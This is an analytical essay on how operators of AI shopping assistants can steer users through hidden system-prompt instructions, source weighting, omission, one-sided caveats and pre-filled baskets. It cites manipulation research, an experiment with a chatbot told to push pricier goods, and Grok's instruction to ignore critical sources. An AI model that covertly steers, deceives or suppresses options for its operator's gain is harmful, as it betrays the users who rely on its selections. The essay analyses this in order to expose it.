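# Steering Users' Choices Through an AI Assistant's Sources, Framing and Defaults

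## What an assistant's operator controls

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini help people decide what to buy, and the companies that run them can influence those decisions. An assistant's *operator* is the company that deploys it and sets its instructions, data sources and interface. *Steering* means shaping the assistant's output so that users more often choose what the operator wants. Some steering is persuasion, in which the output gives reasons or makes appeals in favour of an option. An operator can also steer without argument, for instance by choosing the order of a list.

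Suppose a shopper with $150 to spend asks an assistant for wireless headphones to wear on the train. Two models suit the purpose and fit the budget. Model A has the longer battery life, Model B blocks more noise, and a well-informed person could sensibly buy either. The operator earns a larger commission on Model A, so it gains if more shoppers in this position buy A. It doesn't need to lie to them, because every sentence in the assistant's answer can be true.

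*Decision-support output* is anything the assistant produces that the shopper relies on to choose, such as a recommendation, a follow-up question or a filled shopping basket. *Choice architecture* is the way a choice is laid out: which options appear, their order, their description and what happens if the user does nothing. The arrangement of a shop's shelves is one example. An assistant's software builds a new choice architecture for each request, over several stages, and the operator influences all of them.

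### From the request to the purchase

The operator writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Most of these instructions concern tone, format or forbidden topics, but they could also tell the model to favour expensive products. Zac and Gal, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, describe an experiment with such an instruction. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer users toward more expensive items within the budget. People who used the customised version spent over a euro more on average than the search group, and the Amazon ratings of their purchases were no better.

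The instruction explains only part of that euro, because people who used the ordinary chatbots also spent more than the searchers did. The customised assistant also argued for the different products it put forward, urging one buyer of a black T-shirt to "invest just a bit more", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of selecting products from the effect of persuasion.

The next stage is *retrieval*. A model's training data does not contain today's prices, so the software searches a catalogue, the web or data feeds from shops, and adds what it finds to the text the model uses to write its answer. The operator decides which collections the software searches and how much weight each one gets. This weighting is one side of *source credibility*, which covers both how much the assistant relies on a source when writing an answer and how much the user believes the source when reading it.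 If a testing laboratory prefers Model B and a magazine prefers Model A, an operator that ranks the magazine higher moves the answer toward A without changing any text about either product.

Retrieval might return forty pairs of headphones when the answer has room for perhaps three. Some rule has to cut the list, and the shopper does not see what it removed. If it removes Model B, no later step will restore it. Zac and Gal report that Amazon's own search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots shifted attention to established brands, which often cost more. A rule for cutting the list affects price even if nobody at the operator chose it for that reason.

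While both models are still on the list, the assistant may ask the shopper a clarifying question. Asking how often they can charge their headphones brings battery life to mind and helps Model A, while asking about noisy carriages helps Model B. Questions matter even when no one is trying to steer. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 AI agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask something basic, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Visa was testing competence, so its result doesn't measure the effect of persuasion or silent arrangement.

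The operator can also influence how the answer frames and orders products. *Framing* is describing the same facts so that an option looks better or worse, through wording, emphasis or omission. For example, "lasts all week" and "needs charging every week" can describe the same battery. The operator can influence the wording through the system prompt, or through training if it also develops the model. It can set the order with a fixed rule in the software that displays the products, in which case the model's own ranking may not matter.

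The last stage exists only where an assistant can act. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing or simply approves. If the assistant has already put Model A in the basket and the shopper has only to confirm, Model A is the default. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works roughly this way. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This step protects well against a wrong price or a purchase nobody asked for, but it does little for a shopper who would have preferred Model B, because checking that the basket holds Model A doesn't involve comparing the two models.

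### Operators and outsiders

The maker of Model A also has a stake in the answer and would like its product to come first in every operator's assistant. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, compares this pressure to search engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that they rank well. It predicts that people will adapt their writing to win placement in AI responses. Firms are already testing how to do this, according to Zac and Gal. Operators invite some of this material. Constantin notes that OpenAI's guidance for businesses covers how to upload product feeds and set up business profiles in ChatGPT.

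A seller can supply a flattering page, but it has to compete with every other seller's page. The operator decides whether the assistant reads that page and how much weight to give it, and the operator's own instructions can apply across every conversation. An operator that wants useful answers has a reason to filter out sellers' tricks, which gives users some protection against outsiders. When the operator itself is steering users, the party that would normally do the filtering has a motive not to.

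An option may also be missing from an assistant's list because the seller has kept it off. Amazon stops other companies' agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets. Sometimes the operator changes partway through a purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes one such handover. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket, so Google controls the recommendation and Walmart controls what happens after it.

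### Why people hand over the selection

Doing the headphone search properly means finding the candidates, comparing prices and reading many reviews. An assistant can do this in less time than a cup of coffee takes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Makes the Holiday Shopping List but Who Gets the Sale?* (2026). Users can also describe what they want in ordinary sentences. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google told advertisers that queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, are on average three times as long as traditional searches.

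An assistant that its operator has set up purely in the shopper's interest turns the shopper's description into a short list by leaving out everything unsuitable. This filtering is most of the service, but the shopper cannot check it without repeating the search, which would take the time the assistant was meant to save. Users who follow the advice to "just verify the answer" therefore lose most of the benefit of using the assistant. Steering by omission relies on the same difficulty of checking.

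An assistant does not always make a task easier. In Zac and Gal's experiment, people who used a chatbot found the task harder and trusted the help less than people who used ordinary search. This may be because a 15-euro garment is too small a purchase to need advice. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

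### Advertising in assistants, late 2026

OpenAI announced its plan for advertising on 16 January 2026 (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*) and began showing ads in the United States on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*). The ads went to logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. The more expensive personal plans and the business and education plans had no ads. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the programme covered 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used it.

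OpenAI originally put a labelled ad at the bottom of the answer, and it promises that ads do not affect the answer above. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the mechanism as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The winner pays a price set by the runner-up's bid, and a well-matched product can beat a higher bid for a poorly matched one. In October the ads began to appear in other places. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported a test of picture ads that appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

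How often users see ads depends heavily on what they ask. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts through ChatGPT and found ads on about 26% of them. The firm's earlier figure for Google's AI Mode was about 29%. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing users of different incomes and ethnic groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads over more than 127,000 conversations, or about one per 35. Accounts with lower simulated incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. Both studies count labelled ads, but they don't measure whether the ads changed anyone's choice or look for steering inside the answers.

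In AI Mode, Google places listings marked "Sponsored" alongside the generated recommendations. Sood reported on 29 October that Google was extending these ads from the United States to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom due before the end of the year. Google also introduced ads on follow-up questions for American users, so a shopper who asks for headphones and then narrows the price range may see a new ad. Schwartz found these ads live in early November (*Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, 2026), and a few days later Rijo reported four sponsored placements in a single answer (*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, 2026). On 5 December, Dosi reported that Google was also planning ads based on users' conversations in the separate Gemini app, citing a Google DeepMind job listing (*Google Gemini, in arrivo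 la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, 2026).

Other companies handle advertising differently. *Generative AI Advertising* compared official policies as of May 2026. Microsoft put ads below its Copilot assistant's answers and introduced each with an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Anthropic had committed to keeping its assistant Claude free of ads. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus already showed ads in January, according to Schneier on Security.

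OpenAI and Microsoft both say their ads are separate from the answer. That separation is a design decision, and researchers have built systems without it. *LERA* (2026) presents an auction for ads inside the generated text. In one test, the software splits the response into segments and, as the text grows, decides which ad to insert and whether another is needed, up to a limit of three ads.

### Assistants that can buy

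OpenAI launched a purchasing feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon backed away from it, and by March 2026 had moved to a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Payment returned with Wallet, which opened to American subscribers of the Pro plan through the company's personal agents, called dots, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The retailer QVC lets outside agents complete purchases, and Target's customers can get product ideas inside ChatGPT and buy the products in a single checkout.

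AI assistants still account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites. PYMNTS counts about 61 million American consumers who start their shopping research with AI, but almost 60% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. For most people, then, an assistant influences what they choose, but they still make the purchase themselves. This makes the earlier stages of the headphone case more pressing today than the prepared basket.

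Not every operator earns a commission like the one in that case yet. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, Constantin reports. A retailer with its own assistant already has a direct interest in what shoppers buy. Walmart has said that Sparky's users spend 35% more per order than its average customer, but people with large orders may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure is not evidence of steering. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. A shopper who did that would set the $150 limit and might never learn that Model B existed.

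## How steering differs from persuasion and advertising

An operator that leaves Model B off the list may change what the shopper buys without showing an advertisement or persuading the shopper that Model A is better, because the shopper never compares the two. Whether that is manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers and AI researchers disagree about. The definition researchers choose also affects what they study. A team that thinks of manipulation as something that happens in conversation will count manipulative sentences and may never look at the list.

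### Six kinds of influence

*Persuasion* works through reasons or appeals, so an output counts as persuasion if it contains something the shopper can consider and reject. "Model A goes longer between charges, which suits a daily commute" qualifies. So does "you deserve the better pair", although it is a poor reason. Some writers use the word differently. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses it for rational persuasion, meaning reasons a person can evaluate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation.

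*Advertising* is a message that a sponsor pays to place. Unlike persuasion, which is defined by its content, advertising is defined by who paid for the message and where it appears. A paid message counts as advertising if the operator could delete it without changing the rest of the answer. A banner for Model A below the answer meets this test even if it contains only a photograph.

*Nudging* is changing the setting of a choice to influence the outcome, without removing options or changing what they cost. The same options must remain within easy reach. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for changes meant to help the chooser, such as a default that encourages people to save for retirement. An operator that moves Model A to the top of a list that still includes Model B is also nudging, though for its own benefit. Removing Model B from the list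 would not be nudging, because users could no longer easily choose it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls the commercial version "nudging for profit", following the legal scholar Ryan Calo.

*Deception* is intentionally causing a false belief, with or without a false statement. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives the example of an airline ticket that costs "just $199" until fees bring it to $299. An assistant that says "Here are the pairs that fit your budget" can likewise deceive a shopper if the operator has removed one that also fits and wants the shopper to believe the list is complete.

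*Coercion* leaves a person only one acceptable option. A robber's threat works only if the victim understands it, so the test for coercion is whether the influence depends on the person knowing that the other options are closed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power by hiding results from a user who relies on it. But a shopper can usually open another browser tab. Omission also narrows a person's options, but unlike coercion it works best when the person doesn't notice it.

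*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, often because it is hidden. Susser et al., Carroll et al. and El-Sayed et al. all treat deception as a form of manipulation, but they and others disagree about the test for manipulation.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it. People can usually allow for influences they know about, as when a shopper knows that a salesman earns commission, but they can't adjust for a hidden one. The definition fits well with arranging people's options without telling them. Susser and colleagues think it plausible that even a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, because the placement works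 outside the customers' awareness and uses a bias in how they choose. They add that the benefit may justify it.

Omission is harder to fit into this account. A cafeteria display relies on a mental shortcut, but a shopper who sees Model A beside two worse pairs and picks Model A has reasoned well. The only weakness the operator has exploited is the shopper's inability to check the list. Susser and colleagues also count weaknesses that come from a person's circumstances, such as financial desperation, so their definition can probably stretch to cover reliance on someone else's list.

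*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in March 2026, points out that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though these are usually obvious to the person on the receiving end. Susser and colleagues would describe them as attempts at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. Noggle's own "Mistake Account" doesn't require secrecy. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, too much attention to something unimportant, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. An assistant that makes the shopper dwell on battery life more than their commute warrants has induced a mistake of attention, even if every fact it gives is correct. But if the two models would suit the shopper equally well, buying Model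 A is not a mistake. On this account, the manipulation would then have to involve some other mistake, perhaps the belief that the assistant picked Model A for the shopper's sake.

Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He tries eight versions of the definition and, for law and policy, prefers one that sets lies and deception aside. He admits that it is a little too broad, since condescending to people also fails to respect that capacity. In his view, a supermarket manipulates its customers when it puts high-profit goods at eye level to raise revenue. He doesn't consider a default manipulative if nobody hides anything and people can easily opt out, but a car-rental website that adds costly insurance by default may be manipulating its customers.

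Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation but describe four dimensions on which definitions vary: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They study AI systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it, so a system has an *incentive* when influencing people raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if something like reasoning or planning about the effect drives its behaviour. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* depends on whether they would have been better off without the influence.

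Two of these dimensions, incentive and intent, are easier to establish for an operator than for a machine. A commission contract shows the incentive, and a ranking rule or system prompt may show the intent. Covertness and harm remain difficult to establish. A shopper may know that an AI system compiled the list but not how it ranked the products, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle which of these facts a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly.

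Even an operator's intent can be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers software that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever produces the most sales. The software may settle on a layout that no person chose, but that would count as manipulative if someone had. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence shows others real reasons for acting. On that view, an operator that optimises for sales and never examines what produces them can manipulate its users without planning to.

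Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in reply that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy must be shown separately. This argument is compatible with defining manipulation as hidden influence, but it means that proof of a hidden commission wouldn't by itself show that the shopper had lost control of the decision.

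### What a conversational measure misses

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation in conversations between people and an AI model. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They follow El-Sayed and colleagues in treating manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. They treat nudging as related but distinct, because nudging "alters the choice architecture".

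The study's counts reflect this classification. A second model searched the conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A model produces all eight through what it writes in a message, so an assistant could omit Model B, rank by commission and fill the basket in advance without producing any of them.

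The finance experiment can test whether a conversation moves people more than one-sided reading does, but not how much the one-sided selection itself moves them. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some discussed the choice with a model that argued for one of the funds. The comparison group instead turned over information cards, three favourable to one fund and three unfavourable to the other. No group received a balanced set of cards, so the effect of the selection can't be measured. Everyone also saw a plain description of both funds in random order, which cancels out any advantage of coming first.

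The health experiment, in which people chose between two invented food supplements, suggests that the selection may have had a considerable effect. The cards were more effective there than in finance or public policy. When Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a goal but didn't tell it to use manipulative cues, people who already leaned toward the favoured supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the model than after reading the cards. The cards held enthusiastic and critical reviews, so they combined selection with persuasion. The study measures the effect of talking to a model that argues for one side, with both honest and manipulative arguments, but not the effect of silently arranging what people see.

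El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is wider than the eight cues. It covers outputs that exploit "cognitive biases and heuristics", which could include a default that works through inertia. But it also requires that the output be likely to convince people, and a pre-filled basket may work without convincing anyone.

### Whether an arrangement can manipulate

The hidden-influence account and Sunstein's account together support an argument that an operator can manipulate users by arranging a choice, without persuading them:

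1. The arrangement gives the user no reason to prefer the favoured option.
2. The user takes the output as a selection made for them.
3. The operator made the selection to benefit someone else.
4. The user would object on learning this.

A user in this position relies on the assistant's selection while misunderstanding its purpose. They have no argument to examine, and they can't take a commission into account if they don't know it exists.

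The way options are arranged may itself give people a reason to choose one. Shoppers may treat first place in a list as a recommendation, and Sunstein notes that a default can act as a suggestion about what to choose. But if commission decided the order, the reason is a bad one, and shoppers would drop it if they learned where it came from. Counting the order as a reason therefore brings the case closer to deception. Omitting a product gives no reason, because its absence suggests nothing to someone who has never heard of it.

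Users expect different things from different assistants. People who open Walmart's assistant Sparky presumably expect it to sell Walmart's goods. ChatGPT offers help with almost anything, and OpenAI promises that ads don't influence its answers, so its users have more reason to think it chooses what to show them for their benefit. According to Noggle's survey, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan proposed that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. That would explain why a list that is unremarkable from a shop is objectionable from an adviser. Users may trust assistants less than this argument assumes, since few adults trust AI to handle transactions. But a person who refuses to give an assistant their card can still believe that its list is impartial.

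In the headphone case, the selection clearly serves the operator. Most philosophers wouldn't excuse it on the grounds that Model A is a good product at a fair price and the shopper loses nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, and showing that well-meant nudges help people doesn't settle the debate about them. Sunstein thinks a dealer can manipulate you into buying a car that you go on to enjoy.

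The defence is also based on the wrong shoppers, because the commission makes no difference to people who would have bought Model A anyway. It affects those who would otherwise have bought Model B, many of whom care about noise. Some had almost no preference between the two and lose little, while others lose the feature they wanted most. If the operator promotes a *dominated option*, one that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none, everyone steered away from the better product loses something. Sunstein argues more generally in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's.

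The claim that users would object is partly a prediction about people, and researchers could test it by telling users about the steering. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover manipulation feel "played", and Sunstein says that they feel betrayed or used. But an objection alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because shoppers might also resent learning a shop's profit margin, and a high margin isn't manipulation. The objection must be to *how the selection was made* and come from someone who had relied on it.

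Operators can reasonably reply that if everyone knows assistants earn commission, the bias isn't hidden, and on Susser and colleagues' account a known influence is one more thing people can consider. This reply works for a salesman who praises one product, because the customer can discount the praise. It works less well for a list, because a shopper who knows that the operator earns commission on some products still doesn't know which ones, how much the order changed or what is missing. A general notice in the terms of service discloses the motive but not its effect on a particular answer. A line above the list such as "We earn more on Model A and have placed it first", with a button to sort by noise reduction, would disclose both, and it would then be wrong to call the bias hidden.

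One objection to the conclusion is that an assistant has to put something first, and any order will favour some product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that push wasn't. Similarly, an operator has to choose some order, but it could choose by fit, by price or at random, so the need for an order doesn't excuse choosing by commission. The objection does defeat the broader claim that any order that affects sales is manipulative. An operator that ranks by fit has done nothing wrong if Model A sells better as a result.

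Some philosophers would object to the word "manipulation" here. Claudia Mills reserves it for changing something in a person's mind, as distinct from changing the external features of their situation. The political scientist William Riker also used it for changing the situation, as when politicians win by adding an amendment designed to sink a bill. An assistant's list is hard to place on either side of Mills's distinction. When the operator cuts Model B from the list, shops still sell it at the same price and the shopper could still buy it, but the shopper's idea of what is for sale has changed. Mills's distinction may therefore count the omission as a change in the mind, which would still make it manipulation in her sense if the other premises hold.

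### Five ways to favour Model A

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests setting the definition aside and asking what is troubling about a particular influence, for example whether it is hidden or plays on a weakness. Sunstein reproduces her questions as a checklist. The answers differ across five versions of the headphone case, although the operator favours Model A for the same commission in each.

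When a labelled ad appears beside an assistant's answer, the shopper can see it, knows that someone paid for it, and can ignore it without losing anything from the answer. The ad is also persuasion if it makes a claim or an appeal. Its placement isn't manipulative if the shopper notices the label, but its content might be. Philosophers have argued for decades over ads that give no information and work by association, such as a picture of a serene traveller. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp think that such ads can manipulate, while Robert Arrington thinks that advertising very seldom does.

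**Listing the sponsored model first** is a nudge for profit, since both models appear and the shopper can compare them. It closely resembles Sunstein's supermarket example. A heading such as "Best for you" would make it deceptive if commission set the order. Without a heading, the case is borderline and depends largely on whether the shopper reads the order as a ranking by quality. The operator could easily resolve the doubt by stating how it sorted the list.

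If the assistant leaves Model A's rival off the list, the shopper can't compare the two and has no sign that anything is missing. Careful reasoning doesn't help, because the shopper is reasoning from the incomplete list. The assistant could add a sound argument for Model A, which would be rational persuasion based on incomplete information. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. If the shopper assumes that the assistant chose the list for them, all four premises apply, and this is the clearest case of manipulation without persuasion.

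An assistant can steer a shopper by giving true caveats only for the rival product. For example, it warns that Model B needs frequent charging but doesn't mention that Model A lets in more noise. The warning is a reason against Model B, so this version is partly persuasion. The omission also influences the shopper, who may conclude that Model A has no comparable drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe the same technique with the example of a person who tells someone about real, recent crashes to keep them off a plane. If the operator intends the shopper to draw the false conclusion about Model A, it is deceiving them with true statements. An experiment that varied the caveats would measure the combined effect of persuasion and selective description.

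When a sponsored model is already in the basket, the shopper can see the product and price and can decline, which meets part of Sunstein's condition for an acceptable default. But the operator hasn't revealed why it chose this model, or that Model B came close. Declining also leaves the shopper with an empty basket and a search to restart, so opting out is harder than it looks. If the basket screen showed Model B as an alternative, gave the reason for the choice and let the shopper switch with one tap, there would be little to object to. A person who asked the assistant to buy any decent pair has less to complain about, but even they probably assumed it would choose in their interest.

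### Influence inside the advice

Of the five versions, only the one with the labelled ad has a part the operator could remove without changing the advice. An advertisement comes from a known sponsor and occupies its own space, so a regulator can require a label on it and a shopper can give it less weight. When the commission affects which products appear or which drawbacks the assistant mentions, it influences the advice itself. A regulator then has no particular sentence to label as the advertisement, and nowhere to put a label for a product the assistant left out.

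Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei build on this contrast in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. They argue that researchers should study commercial influence as an intervention in the process that generates the answer, and stop treating it mainly as a question of where ads go. They measure it by its effect:

$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

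Here *x* is a product, *u* is the user's preferences, and *c* is the context, such as the request. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with the intervention π. The second is the same probability with no intervention. The influence is the difference between them.

Qiu and Mei then sort interventions into four tiers by what they change. Product mentions, the most visible tier, change which product the answer names. Framing changes the category or story the answer uses to present the choice. Behavioural redirection changes what the user does next, through defaults, suggested steps or the choice of an outside service. Preference shaping works over many conversations and changes what the user wants. The tiers can overlap in one answer, and they get harder to detect in roughly this order. In the headphone case, the labelled ad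 is a product mention, the one-sided caveats are framing and the filled basket is redirection. Omission can be framing, or redirection if it happens because the assistant consults only one shop.

Framing can promote a product even if the assistant recommends it just as often under each framing as before. Suppose the assistant frames the choice around battery life half the time and around noise the other half. It recommends Model A in 80% of the battery answers and 20% of the noise answers, so it recommends Model A 50% of the time overall. If the operator raises the share of battery answers to 90%, Model A's overall share becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, and the influence is 24 percentage points. Someone who checked each kind of answer separately would still find rates of 80% and 20%.

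This kind of influence may also attract buyers who don't need their names to appear. Qiu and Mei give the example of an electric-vehicle industry that pays for answers emphasising the advantages of electric cars. Current advertising systems charge for views or clicks and have no obvious way to price such a service.

Qiu and Mei argue that a commercial intervention is trustworthy only if it is ethically permissible and meets three practical conditions. Users, auditors or regulators must be able to tell that it happened and which part of the process it affected. Someone must be able to estimate what the answer would have been without it. Users or auditors must be able to discount it, opt out of it or reverse it. A labelled ad that users can turn off largely meets these conditions. A hidden ranking by commission meets none of them for the shopper, although the operator could estimate its effect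 by running the same requests without the commission rule.

The framework covers payments from outside companies, a platform's preference for its own products, and tampering by outsiders who plant text for the model to find. The operator does the steering in the first two cases but is a victim in the third. All three can affect the answer in similar ways but need different remedies: disclosure for payments, competition law for self-preference, and better security for tampering.

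Qiu and Mei's formula measures influence, which isn't the same as manipulation. A prominent, honest ad could have a large effect, and a secret omission might have none if every shopper would have chosen Model A anyway. Qiu and Mei accept that some commercial influence helps people who face too many options. Their formula also requires a comparison with a version of the assistant without the intervention, and that version isn't neutral. A model may favour certain brands because of its training data, and its answers vary from one run to the next. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that this makes commercial framing hard to distinguish from the model's own leanings. The comparison is fairly simple for a single written instruction, because the operator can delete the instruction and run the requests again. If the operator has trained the model on sales data, the comparison would require a second model trained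 without that data.

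## Which sources the assistant trusts and how it presents them

An assistant can't try on headphones, so its advice depends on what laboratories, magazines, shops and customers have written about them. An operator can favour Model A by ranking a magazine that prefers it above a testing laboratory that prefers Model B. The operator can also have the assistant call the magazine "a leading audio title" and the laboratory "one test site", which affects how much the shopper trusts each one. Or the assistant can omit both names and state only that Model A is better for commuting, so the shopper can judge the claim only by how much they trust the assistant.

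These choices don't have to match. An answer can cite the laboratory prominently and still follow the magazine.

### How models choose between sources

Models favour some sources even when no operator tells them to. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each model searched the web and selected from up to ten results. The researchers compared pairs of results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in each position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, choosing its products an estimated 11 to 25 percentage points more often than equally suitable ones from an average source.

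This preference could outweigh how well a result fitted the request. Song and colleagues also paired results so that one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, models that selected only one of the two typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, the figure was 2%.

The researchers kept each listing's text and swapped only the displayed source, to rule out the possibility that favoured sites had better listings in ways the requirements didn't capture. In the shopping tests, the models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was shown with the favoured source.

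An operator can change these preferences with one line. When a listing gave no price, some models assumed that a favoured retailer would be cheap. To reduce this bias, Song and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the *disfavoured* retailer usually has low prices. Across five models, this cut how often they chose the favoured retailer's product by 7 to 23 points. An operator could use the same kind of sentence to create a bias.

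Training can have a similar effect. The researchers trained three small models on product comparisons in which an invented retailer had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that retailer in 70–75% of comparisons between equally good products, up from about half.

A model's preference for a source is harder to remove than to redirect. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected, and telling the models not to be biased had little effect. Song and colleagues likewise found that telling models a retailer's name had nothing to do with its prices barely changed their choices. But when Khan and colleagues asked one model to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it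 picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time instead of 48%.

Both studies measure silent selection by models, with no attempt to persuade anyone, and neither tested the effect on human users.

### Leaving a source out

An operator can keep a laboratory's findings out of the assistant's answers in two ways. It can remove the laboratory's site from the collection that the software searches. The model then never receives the findings, so asking it what it left out won't recover them. The operator can also let the software retrieve the findings but instruct the model to ignore them, which requires a written instruction that someone may discover.

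In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture made it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. This account of who was responsible comes only from xAI, but fact-checkers at Euronews (2025) corroborated that the instruction was gone.

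The instruction seems to have weakened Grok's answers without reversing them. In an archived conversation that Euronews describes, a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. Grok replied that it lacked the data to be definite but that Musk was "a notable contender". After xAI removed the instruction, Grok named Musk without hedging. One conversation can't show how large the effect was. The model may also have learned about Musk during training, and an instruction about sources wouldn't erase that. The instruction was an example of silent arrangement, since it gave users no argument in Musk's favour.

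People caught the change because xAI lets the public read Grok's system prompts. Users of most assistants can see only the answer and its citations. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how companies try to influence AI answers, that citations show only the sources left after filtering. Shoppers must already know of the laboratory to visit its site or ask the assistant about it by name.

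Rewording the question isn't a reliable check either. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions and their paraphrases to seven OpenAI and Google models. With the Google models, every paraphrase changed which websites the answer cited. The laboratory might therefore be missing from one answer by chance, and a shopper would need to ask many times to tell whether a rule was excluding it.

### Changing how much a source counts

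Search software typically scores the pages it finds and passes only the top few to the model. If it passes five, lowering the laboratory's score slightly could drop its page from fifth to sixth, which has the same effect on that answer as a ban. An operator can also let the page through and tell the model to give it less weight. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok had been given new instructions to assume that some information from the media is biased. Users complained that its answers had moved to the right, and an expert attributed the shift to the new instruction.

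If the assistant still cites a source it has given less weight, the shopper can open the link and compare the source with the answer. They might find that the laboratory measured a large difference in noise that the answer mentions only in passing. But they can't see how much weight the assistant gave the laboratory, or whether an instruction reduced that weight.

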